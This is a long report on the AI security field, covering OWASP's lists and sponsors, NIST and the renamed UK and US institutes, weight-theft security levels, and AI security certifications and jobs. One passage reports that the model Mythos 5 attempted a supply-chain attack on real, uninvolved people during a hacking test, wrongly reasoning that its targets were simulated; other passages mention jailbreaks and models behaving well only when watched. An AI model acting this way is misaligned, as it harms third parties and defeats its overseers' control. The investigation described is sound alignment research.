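OpenAI's plan to buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, stands out because the buyer develops models. OpenAI intends to build the tools into Frontier, its platform for companies' agents, according to an entry in PrivSource's *SentinelOne to Acquire Prompt Security*. This creates a conflict of interest, since customers may use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals. But a developer that owns the testing tool can pass failures to the people who train its models, whereas a firewall company can block a bad action but usually can't correct the model that produced it.

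Few AI security products help a company once something has gone wrong. Zeltser's catalogue has nine products for responding to an AI incident and two for recovering from one, although he and Yu searched for them specifically. They mostly found announcements, promised features and ordinary recovery tools with an AI label. Zeltser attributes the gap to the work depending more on people than on technology, and he advises companies to assign it to named staff instead of waiting for a product. If he is right, a distinct occupation has the most room to grow in this work, which includes deciding whether to shut down an agent that is halfway through paying a thousand invoices and then finding out which payments were wrong.

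### Sellers and the OWASP lists

Sellers of AI security products build on OWASP's work. Fujitsu said it used OWASP's mappings and best practices in developing its scanners. Cisco advertised that Robust Intelligence's tests corresponded to OWASP's risks. Trend Micro said in a brochure that its security platform protects against seven of the ten risks on OWASP's 2025 list, including excessive agency. OWASP (2026) also listed former sponsors that larger firms had bought, including Lakera, Prompt Security and CalypsoAI, and said the purchases underscored the "foundational role" of its frameworks in shaping the market, though the purchases alone don't show that.

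Some of these companies also sponsor OWASP. In November 2024, OWASP (2024) announced its second list for language models and a sponsorship programme in the same press release. The programme began with eleven sponsors, including Lakera, Prompt Security and Palo Alto Networks. Nine more had joined by April 2025, and others have followed. OWASP said that the foundation gave the project behind the list only limited resources and that the project needed money for research and education. According to OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment*, a year's sponsorship costs from $7,500 for a small start-up at the Silver level to $35,000 for a large company at the Gold level.

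According to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*, sponsors get their logos on the project's website and in each document it produces, along with joint webinars and badges for their own marketing. Under the same terms, if a larger company buys a sponsor, the fee rises to match the new owner's size. A start-up paying $7,500 would owe $15,000 if a firm with more than 1,000 employees bought it.

OWASP also publishes a product directory, the *AI Security Landscape*, which lists 238 commercial and 40 open-source entries. Readers can sort them by the Top 10 risk they address, so a buyer can find out who sells a filter for prompt injection, but not whether the filter works. OWASP warns that the directory is neither comprehensive nor an endorsement. Companies submit their own entries, and OWASP says it reviews them for accuracy and rejects any that mention competitors. Some entries still contain sales claims,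 such as "the industry's fastest guardrails" and the world's largest dataset of its kind.

Critics can reasonably object that companies selling protection against AI risks help decide which risks matter. Palo Alto Networks says it contributes to the Top 10, Lasso Security and NeuralTrust describe themselves as both sponsors and contributors, and an architect at Straiker calls himself an active contributor. This can affect the list even if everyone acts honestly, because people who work on prompt injection all day will tend to think it important, and their employers gain if customers agree.

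OWASP replies that sponsorship has no effect on how the project is run, and that anyone may contribute. It has also published its ranking method for 2026. The dates give OWASP some support, since prompt injection already topped the list in 2023, more than a year before the sponsorship programme began.

This answers the suspicion, for which there is no evidence, that sponsors buy places on the list. It is less convincing about the influence of sponsors' staff. Prompt Security's chief executive said that his company had supported the project from the start, so companies were involved before there were sponsorship fees. An open process also favours people with time to take part. A start-up can pay an engineer to spend a week on OWASP's documents and count it as marketing, whereas a hospital's security manager would probably have to do the work in the evenings. The published method shows how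 OWASP counted the votes, but a reader would also need to know who cast them. OWASP could test for bias by comparing the rankings of voters who work for security companies with those of voters who only buy from them. If both groups put prompt injection first, the objection would be much weaker.

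## Governments and AI safety groups adopt the word security, 2023 to 2026

OWASP started with security and gradually added failures that involve no attacker. Governments at first treated safety and security separately, but in 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. AI safety groups took up security for a different reason, the fear that someone would steal the most powerful models.

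### Safety and security at NIST

The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for industry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "safe" separately from "secure and resilient" among its seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that defines them, calls a system safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. Security also includes resilience, the ability to return to normal after an unexpected setback.

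This is a narrow definition of safety. If an email assistant accidentally reveals why an employee is on sick leave, nobody's life, health or property is in danger, so the leak would probably come under privacy or reliability, which NIST lists separately. Alignment isn't on the list. NIST comes closest when it advises that people should be able to shut down or modify a system that deviates from what they intended.

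NIST also refers readers to different fields under the two headings. For safety it recommends borrowing from transport and healthcare, and for security it points to its own Cybersecurity Framework. A company that follows this advice may well assign safety and security to different departments, although NIST warns that addressing each characteristic separately won't make a system trustworthy. NIST is now revising the framework.

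In March 2025 NIST published *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies attacks on AI. It leaves out failures that happen without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. For models that generate text or images, it adds "misuse enablement" to the usual three aims of attackers, which are breaching availability, integrity and privacy. Misuse enablement means deliberately getting round the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use, for example with a jailbreak.

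Under this definition, a jailbreak is an attack even if the resulting text is harmless, and Qi and colleagues take the same view. The restrictions can include alignment training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The taxonomy therefore treats alignment training as a defence that security staff should expect people to attack. It does not cover whether the training taught the model what its developer intended. It lists "misaligned outputs" as a violation of integrity, so the phrase there refers to outputs that an attacker causes.

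NIST's cybersecurity staff have also been writing a guide to applying the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft of this Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. More than 6,500 people had joined the group advising on it over the previous year. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend against cyberattacks, and withstanding attacks that use AI. None of these areas covers a model that goes wrong by itself. NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026, but that November its project page, titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "reviewing comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term federal agencies have begun to use in place of "AI".

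The division is less strict when something has already gone wrong. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. The resulting report, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Treating attacks and accidents together makes practical sense, because staff who find that an agent has deleted a database must stop the agent and restore the data before they know whether anyone attacked it. But accidents may then end up with the security department by default.

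### Britain's institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to eWeek, its stated goal then was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

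Most of this is about protecting the country from people who misuse AI. A small part is about protecting AI systems from attackers, which is the work that companies such as Lakera sell. "Security" in the institute's new name therefore means something close to national security.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He said his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI. He also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the country must not ignore them. So although the announcement never mentioned misalignment, Kyle told Parliament that it was still the institute's concern.

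The institute's later work supports this. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking ability of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, when the model attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out why.

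They found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, which suggests that it was not just making an honest mistake. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A security team could have closed the incident after containing the attack and warning the targets, but the institute went on to investigate what was wrong with the model, which is alignment research.

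The AI Security Institute has also studied how chatbots persuade people, and has measured how far models that anyone can download lag behind the best private ones at hacking. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. They add that it has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, so the work depends on the companies' goodwill.

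### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security. The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

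The centre's duties included writing guidelines on the security of AI systems, arranging voluntary tests with developers, comparing American and foreign models, and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Its evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those to cybersecurity and biosecurity and those from chemical weapons. The list doesn't mention bias or misalignment. The U.S. Department of Commerce asked the centre to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. An alignment researcher would want American models checked too, since a model can acquire unwanted aims in training wherever it is trained. The statement neither requires nor forbids such checks.

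By November 2026 the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in.

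The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on the safety of particular AI systems. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that this will let politicians soften the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

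The centre still makes some of its work public. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft guide, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for instance in making a weapon. A guide to testing is useful to other evaluators, but it doesn't give the public the results for any particular model.

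### Did the agenda narrow?

Many observers thought the British renaming was a retreat. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* announced that AI safety was dead and that the institute would now devote itself to countering cyber threats. AI Now, a research institute critical of the technology industry, thought the government was turning its attention to the use of AI in defence and national security.

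Kyle, however, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Opinion on the American centre was similarly divided. Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

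Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, published the month Britain renamed its institute, reported the more specific worry that a narrow definition would leave out ethical concerns such as biased decisions. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, feared that people would come to see AI safety as a matter of censorship, although it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that pays outsiders to find flaws, said some safety work was continuing in Britain, such as preventing AI-made images of child abuse. Sestito doubted that the new names would matter much for regulation, because he thought everything done so far had been "largely ineffective anyway". His criticism applies to both the old and new policies, and doesn't support the claim that the institutes' work stayed the same.

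In Britain, bias did leave the institute's remit, and people who regard discrimination as the main harm from AI lost an institute that had promised to look at it. Alignment research survived, and the Mythos 5 investigation is a better example of it than the announcement would have led readers to expect. The evidence since the announcement therefore supports neither the obituaries nor Kyle's assurance. The American centre has a narrower official list of duties, and its case is harder for outsiders to judge because it doesn't publish its evaluations.

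Industry has sometimes used the word "safety" for security work. The Cloud Security Alliance, an association for companies that use and sell cloud services, named its programme the AI Safety Initiative. Ken Huang (2024), who co-chaired two of its working groups, explained that the first publications would be about security and that safety was a long-term objective. An organisation's name is therefore weak evidence of the kind of work it does.

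### Fear of stolen weights

AI safety groups took an interest in security partly because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The thief can run the model without the developer's filters or the staff who watch for misuse, and can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, which the developer may have spent years teaching it to do. Many people in these groups also feared a race in which a laboratory that paused to test its model would lose its lead to a government that had stolen a copy.

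In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would invest in protecting unreleased model weights, including from their own employees. The promise did not specify how much protection was enough. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

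| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
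| SL5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each step multiplies the attacker's budget by ten or a hundred, so a laboratory at SL3 is far from ready to stop a determined state. Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping the weights on a few closely watched systems, giving fewer people access to them, and hiring outsiders to try to steal them. They thought SL5 was not yet possible and that laboratories would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

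One defence against theft of a model's weights relies on the size of the file. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection that carries a gigabit per second. If the laboratory limits outgoing traffic from those machines to ten megabits per second, the copy takes more than nine days, which gives staff much longer to notice, though the limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. It hardly affects customers, because the text of a chatbot's answer is tiny compared with the weights.

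Most laboratories' commitments fall well short of SL5. In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger security, including limits on outgoing traffic. The measures were meant to stop criminals and most other attackers, but explicitly not states that target the company with their most sophisticated methods. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, partly because one company cannot reach the highest levels of security by itself.

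All of these commitments are voluntary. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new safety pact, but according to ABC News his administration has not said how it will check that they comply. Outsiders must rely largely on a laboratory's own account of which RAND level it has reached.

### Training and meetings

Protecting weights requires security engineers, and AI safety groups had few of them. By 2023, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do the most good, was recommending information security, largely because someone might steal dangerous AI. Someone who followed this advice would train in an established profession, learning to protect servers, passwords and staff for a new kind of employer, and might never study an attack on a model.

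The AI Security Forum brings together people from laboratories, government and the security industry, and has met in Las Vegas during the week of DEF CON, when many hackers are in town. The AI Security Bootcamp, a four-week course held in London in August 2025, taught security to researchers and engineers who already worked on AI. These programmes are small compared with the commercial exams that security associations now sell. They also recruit from a different group, teaching security to people who came to AI because they worried about its long-term dangers.

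### AI that finds flaws in software

In 2026 the same groups became interested in models that can find weaknesses in ordinary software. This ability is valuable to software maintainers, but dangerous if criminals get it first. Anthropic's Glasswing project uses the company's models to look for flaws so that maintainers can fix them before anyone exploits them.

Finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it. A maintainer used to a few reports a month would struggle with hundreds, and another model could find any flaw left unfixed. Glasswing uses AI for security work and does not address the weaknesses of AI systems themselves.

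### Whether protecting laboratories crowds out other work

Harriet Farlow, who founded the Australian company Mileva Security Labs and has worked in AI security since about 2020, complains that AI safety groups ignored her field for years and then embraced the wrong part of it. In her experience, these groups usually use "AI security" to mean preventing China from stealing American models. She worries that this focus protects AI companies while businesses and governments install systems that anyone can manipulate with the right sentence.

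This is one practitioner's account, and Farlow sells training in the work she thinks people neglect. AI Now, which sells no such training, raised a related concern about the British institute's move towards defence. It warned that the most advanced models have inherent cyber vulnerabilities, which could threaten national security if armed forces and intelligence agencies come to depend on them.

Stealing a model's weights defeats every other safeguard at once, but only on the thief's copy. The copy that a hospital uses is as easy to fool after the theft as before. A stolen model also loses its value as models that anyone can download catch up. The AI Security Institute found that recent downloadable models were as good at hacking as private models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. An ordinary criminal can therefore wait instead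 of stealing. Theft is most useful to a state that wants the newest model immediately, or wants a model that its developer has decided not to release, and in those cases the argument for giving priority to the weights is strong.

Whether one kind of work takes resources from the other depends on who pays. Companies that deploy AI already buy protection for their own systems from a market with hundreds of products, and a charity's grant for protecting weights is unlikely to reduce that spending. Farlow's complaint is more plausible for charitable money and government attention, since a small institute can't study everything. It is also plausible for organisations that deploy AI but have little to spend on securing it, such as public hospitals. The laboratories' security teams and the sellers of expensive filters don't have much reason to serve them.

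## Certifications, courses and job titles, 2025 to 2026

A public hospital hiring someone to secure its AI systems may have no staff who can judge the candidates, so it may ask for a certificate. Associations that certify cybersecurity staff began offering exams on securing AI in August 2025. Their published exam outlines are the clearest record of what security practitioners think an AI specialist should know, and they contain almost nothing about misalignment.

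### How an exam comes to define a subject

ISC2 is a non-profit association with more than 265,000 certified members and associates. Its best-known credential is the CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional), a broad qualification for experienced security staff. ISC2 renews its exams every three years, starting with a job task analysis and an exam blueprint, followed by question writing, peer review, standard setting and publication (ISC2, 2026).

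A job task analysis is a survey of what practitioners do. Usually a panel of experts drafts a list of tasks, such as checking which files an AI agent can open, and practitioners rate how often they do each task and how much it matters. The ratings determine the blueprint, which lists the exam's subjects, called domains, and the weight of each. For example, in the AI security management exam from ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, the domain on AI technologies and controls accounts for 38% of the 90 questions, or about 34.

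Practitioners then write the questions, and reviewers check that each has one defensible answer. A pilot exam can reveal faults that the reviewers missed. If the best candidates get a question wrong more often than the weakest, it is probably ambiguous or has the wrong answer marked as correct. ISC2 wanted 3,000 volunteers for a pilot of its AI security exam in December 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*).

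Standard setting means choosing the pass mark. In one common method, judges imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate that person's chance of answering each question correctly. If the estimates for a three-question quiz were 90%, 60% and 50%, the candidate would average two correct answers, so the pass mark would be two. Exam bodies often convert results to a scale, so that a pass requires the same ability on an easy version of the exam as on a hard one. ISACA's pass mark is 450 on a scale of 200 to 800, according to DestCert's *Understanding the AAISM Exam*, but this doesn't mean candidates must answer 56% of the questions correctly.

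Each step is sensible, but together they restrict an exam to what current practitioners do and agree on. Suppose that in a survey of 1,000 security staff, 700 regularly review agents' permissions and five investigate whether a model's training rewarded deception. The second task will get little or no weight on the exam, however serious the danger. Courses will then teach what the exam covers, employers will ask for the certificate, and staff will do the work they trained for and report it in the next survey.

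Poireault reports that 10,000 volunteers answered ISC2's surveys for the new exam. Surveying even that many security staff doesn't show what people outside security know about AI. When ISC2 appealed to CISSP holders to help define the exam, it told those who wondered whether they knew enough about AI that they almost certainly did.

Exams can also preserve terms that a field has dropped. CompTIA (2025), which certifies IT workers, published objectives for its AI security exam that include all ten risks from OWASP's 2023 list. Some appear under names such as "overreliance" and "insecure plug-in design", which OWASP had replaced or removed in November 2024. CompTIA launched the exam in February 2026 and expects to retire this version about three years later, according to CompTIA's *SecAI+*, so a candidate could still be memorising the 2023 names in early 2029. CompTIA warns that its list is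 not exhaustive, and it updates the questions between versions, so the exam may be more current than the objectives.

### The credentials compared

Korinchak (2026), in *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role*, found no single best certificate, because the exams suit different jobs. In the table, CISM stands for Certified Information Security Manager, an ISACA credential. GIAC is a certification body affiliated with the SANS Institute, a security training company.

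| Credential | Issuer | Date | Who can take it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) | ISACA | August 2025 | Holders of a CISM or CISSP | Governance and programme management (31%), risk management (31%), technologies and controls (38%) |
| SecAI+ | CompTIA | 17 February 2026 | Anyone; CompTIA recommends 3–4 years in IT and at least 2 in cybersecurity | Basic AI concepts (17%), securing AI systems (40%), AI-assisted security (24%), governance, risk and compliance (19%) |
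| Machine Learning Engineer (GMLE) | GIAC | Announced September 2023 | No listed prerequisite | Using machine learning to find threats |
| Offensive AI Analyst (GOAA) | GIAC | On sale by October 2026 | No listed prerequisite | Using AI to attack systems, as a tester would |
| AI Security Automation Engineer (GASAE) | GIAC | On sale by October 2026 | No listed prerequisite | Using AI to automate security work |
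| AI Platform Security (GAIPS) | GIAC | General sale from 28 July 2026 | No listed prerequisite | Securing applications built on language models, including agents |
| AI Penetration Tester (GAIPT) | GIAC | General sale from 9 February 2027 | Until then, only buyers of the matching SANS course | Attacking AI applications to find their weaknesses |
| Not yet named | ISC2 | Pilot in December 2026, launch expected in early 2027 | People with four years' relevant experience, or an active CISSP or one of five other ISC2 credentials | AI and security fundamentals; governance and ethics; data and models; architecture and access; operations and incidents; threats and testing |

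Only two of GIAC's five exams, GAIPS and GAIPT, are mainly about the security of AI systems. The other three cover the use of AI to attack or defend other things. This matters to employers because someone who can automate the review of security alerts may never have tested whether a chatbot follows instructions in a malicious email. Even SecAI+ gives about a quarter of its marks to the use of AI in ordinary security work.

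Exam format also matters because a practical test is better evidence that someone can do the job, although it too covers only problems that the examiners thought of. Managers taking AAISM answer questions about policies, suppliers and controls. SecAI+ gives candidates 60 minutes for up to 60 questions, some of which require them to perform a task. GIAC tests GAIPS candidates partly on virtual machines, where they use real security tools and code. They have two hours for 54 questions and need 65% to pass, according to Korinchak.

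All four issuers also offer training. ISACA launched AAISM with a review manual, an online course and a database of practice questions. CompTIA released three training products alongside SecAI+, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *CompTIA launches SecAI+ to tackle AI security skills* (2026). GIAC's *Find a Certification* pairs each AI exam it lists with a SANS course. ISC2 (2026) opened an AI Security Academy on 16 November 2026, weeks before its pilot exam. These bodies know the subject well, but they also profit when employers decide their staff need another qualification.

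### ISC2's case for a separate exam

When ISC2 (2026) announced its exam on 15 July, it said the profession lacked a globally recognised standard for proving expertise in AI security. ISACA and CompTIA were already selling exams meant to certify that expertise. Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* reported that ISC2 also created the exam because it had concluded that AI security was now distinct enough to have its own. ISC2 had added AI questions to all nine of its existing exams the year before, but its chief executive, Scott Beale, said members and employers kept asking for a separate credential.

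ISC2 reached this conclusion before it had worked out what the subject covered. Beale told Axios that ISC2 would decide the exam's scope and intended audience over the following five months. In an interview that August, exam staff at ISC2 (2026) said they were still exploring whether there was a need to test deeper, more specialised abilities. Requests from members and employers show that people want a certificate, but they are weaker evidence that it would cover a distinct body of knowledge.

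In other publications, ISC2 stresses how much AI security has in common with the rest of cybersecurity. According to its guide to AI in existing exams, AI appears in more than 50 domains and 200 subtasks, and its exam staff say that AI "is not a niche topic". They reconcile this with a separate exam by arguing that all security staff need some knowledge of AI and a few may need much more. This is a reasonable argument for a specialism. ISC2 already has a separate exam for cloud security, and people who pass it still work in cybersecurity.

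The exam staff also worried that different organisations would define roles and skills differently. A new exam could reduce this confusion if employers adopted it in place of the others, but would increase the confusion if they used it alongside them.

Axios reported in July that ISC2 hoped to begin testing in early 2027, but the work went faster. ISC2 published the pilot's outline on 26 October, and Beale told Poireault that the finished exam might be available as early as January.

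### What the exams ask about misalignment

CompTIA's objectives don't mention misalignment, deception by a model or loss of control. The word "alignment" appears once, in the phrase "alignment with corporate objectives". Candidates have to know about human oversight, and the objectives list "autonomous systems" among the risks without explaining what might go wrong with them.

CompTIA's SecAI+ objectives cover some failures that need no attacker. They include excessive agency, overreliance and hallucinations, although CompTIA lists these as attacks. They also list "accidental data leakage" as a risk, a term that fits an email assistant revealing an employee's sick leave because it was trying to answer a client fully. A candidate who has studied for the exam should know to limit the assistant's access and monitor its replies. The objectives don't cover why a model might follow the wording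 of its instructions in a way its operator didn't want.

The resources that CompTIA expects candidates to use include the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Repository, which covers the danger that an AI system will pursue goals in conflict with human ones. A candidate could learn about misalignment there, but could also pass the exam without doing so.

Of the 22 tasks in ISACA's outline, the closest to alignment is human oversight of an AI system's inputs and outputs, including "trust and safety, quality, explainability, and robustness". A manager who did this well might catch a model misbehaving. But the outline doesn't require knowledge of how training produces such behaviour, or of what to do if a model behaves well only while someone is watching.

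The sample questions in ISACA's *Free AAISM Practice Quiz* show what the exam tests. One asks which contract term matters most when a company buys a customer-service chatbot, and the correct answer is a clear assignment of responsibility for what the system does. Another asks how to align AI governance with business objectives, and the answer is to write a charter. Only one of the twelve questions is about attacks on a model itself, and it asks for the main purpose of adversarial training, which is to make models more resilient to attack. A candidate can answer it without knowing that adversarially trained networks still make many mistakes.

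GIAC's outline for GAIPS uses "aligning" to mean adapting a model to a company's requirements. This is closer to what alignment researchers mean than a charter is, because it concerns the model's behaviour. But a model can meet a company's requirements in every test and still pursue a different goal later.

ISC2's older exams come closest to covering misalignment. In its guide, ISC2 says that holders of a qualification for security administrators can support investigations in which AI was "either the target or the perpetrator". In the section on the CISSP, it warns that an AI system might gain unauthorised access to data while it is learning or operating. In both cases the system itself may be doing something wrong, but the guide discusses permissions and evidence rather than the system's aims. None of the six domain titles in ISC2's new exam mentions misalignment.

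There are good reasons to leave much of alignment research out of certification exams. An exam question needs an answer that experts agree on, and nobody has a reliable test for hidden goals in a model. A hospital's security specialist also can't retrain a model that the hospital rents. But some alignment findings are settled enough to test and useful to people who only deploy models. An exam could ask why a model's good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use, or why an agent's monitor shouldn't run on the same model as the agent. It could also cover what evidence to keep and send to the developer when an agent misbehaves without an attacker's involvement.

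### How an alignment course differs

Alignment research has courses but no widely used exam. One of the best-known courses is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, an in-person programme in London that lasts about a month. In 2025, participants coded the main parts of a language model, looked for the mechanisms inside a network that produce its answers, and trained agents with reinforcement learning. They also learned to build tests for unwanted tendencies in models, such as seeking power, and finished with a project of their own.

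Participants are mostly good programmers who want to work on AI safety, and they don't need security experience. The programme covers their travel and accommodation, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has paid for it. Anyone can study the materials free online. Former participants have gone on to research fellowships or to Apollo Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models.

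Candidates or their employers pay for security exams, and the certificate is meant to help candidates get or keep a job at any company that uses AI. ARENA's graduates apply to a small number of organisations, where a good research project is more useful than a certificate. The courses also teach different skills. An ARENA graduate might be able to test whether a model tends to mislead its users, but would need other training to cut off a misbehaving agent's access to a hospital's payroll. Someone with a GIAC certificate might know how to cut off the access but not how to test the model.

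### What job postings and surveys show

For its guide to AI security jobs, the SANS Institute (2026) screened 10,643 postings from public recruitment systems and company career sites in September 2026. For each employer that the guide names, someone read the posting and confirmed that it was still open. Pay figures come from the postings. SANS plans to repeat the exercise every quarter.

The guide describes ten roles. Employers were hiring for four of them under separate titles: AI/ML security engineer, AI red team engineer, AI security architect, and AI governance and security risk lead. Five others were existing security jobs with AI duties added, and employers needed the tenth but had not given it a title. SANS concluded that most of this job market "does not look like a new job" and instead resembles the work of a penetration tester, an incident responder or an analyst who monitors alerts,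 with some AI in the description.

The figure of 10,643 is the number of postings SANS screened, not the number of jobs in AI security. Geller (2026), in *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance*, reports that the related SANS tracker showed businesses seeking hundreds of specialists. In March, Rob T. Lee, SANS's chief of research, counted more than 2,500 active postings on job platforms for AI/ML security engineers alone. Job platforms often list the same vacancy several times, so a count that requires someone to read each posting will be lower and more reliable. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that demand collapsed.

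SANS has grown more careful about job titles. Its earlier guide, Lee (2025), *AI Cybersecurity Careers*, promoted emerging roles such as "AI Threat Intelligence Analyst" and listed SANS courses for them. An announcement by GIAC and SANS also named a "Quantum-AI Security Specialist". The 2026 guide is better evidence because it starts from advertised jobs, but it still matches each role to a SANS course and a GIAC exam. Its finding that most of the work belongs to existing jobs could also help sales, since there are far more penetration testers who might buy a course than AI red team engineers.

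A separate SANS and GIAC survey of employers about their staff had 947 respondents, 56% of them in North America. Most were security leaders, and the rest worked in recruitment or human resources or did both jobs. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports that, among organisations adding roles, 34% had filled positions for AI/ML security specialists, 32% for AI security engineers and 30% for AI governance analysts. The shares among all respondents' organisations would be lower, because these percentages exclude organisations that added no roles.

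The survey's main finding was that employers have a bigger problem with staff skills than with staff numbers. Asked to choose, 60% said that not having the right staff was worse than not having enough, and 40% said the reverse. Only 38% gave staff comprehensive training in AI security. More than a quarter said that skills gaps in their teams had led directly to a breach, though this is hard for a manager to establish because most breaches have several causes.

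SANS also announced that certifications had overtaken academic degrees as the top hiring signal, but the figures behind this claim measure different things. Certifications ranked first among methods for checking people's skills, at 64%. Degrees ranked last among hiring priorities, at 17%, while technical capability (55%) and work experience (46%) ranked highest. The survey shows that employers use certifications to check what people know, but not that they would choose a candidate with a certification over one with a degree. People who answer a survey from a certification body may also value certifications more than most people do.

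ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* cites a SANS figure of around $185,000 a year for AI security engineers, which suggests that some employers find these skills scarce. But employers don't agree on what the jobs are. In *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026), Beale says that a bank and a hospital would describe them very differently.

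ISC2 announced the Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition on 20 October 2026 to deal with this problem. It hopes to bring together large employers, recruitment managers, heads of security, standards bodies and governments. The coalition will produce toolkits that help employers describe jobs and help candidates prepare for them, but it will not write new standards. Beale hopes some companies will be trying the toolkits by spring 2027. He expects ISC2's exam to help define the roles, though he says it won't be the only answer. If employers copy their job descriptions from the toolkits, ISC2 will influence both what they ask for and how candidates prove they have it.

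### The "alphabet soup" complaint

Employers were complaining about the number of security certificates before any of the exams in the table existed. Axios' *Employers warn cyber job seekers away from certification "alphabet soup"* (2022) reported that many managers saw no value in a long list of credentials. Dray Agha, a manager at the security company Huntress, said he cared more about applicants' goals, and that many of the best were self-taught. He also pointed out that certificates favour people who can afford them.

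AI has led to more professional certifications. ISACA alone now has three advanced AI credentials, for auditors, security managers and people who manage risk (the last is described in the ISACA AAIR exam outline). A newcomer could easily spend months preparing for an exam that their next employer doesn't know.

But candidates without certificates may be screened out before they reach a manager like Agha. David Gadd, a recruiter quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *You're Hired! The Truth About Certifications in Cybersecurity Careers*, said companies increasingly use certificates as barriers to entry because they get so many applications. Recruitment software often searches for the name of the certificate before anyone reads the application. In the survey that Axios cited, 55% of security workers said their organisations required a certificate that wasn't tied to one company's products. The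 survey came from ISC2, which sells such certificates.

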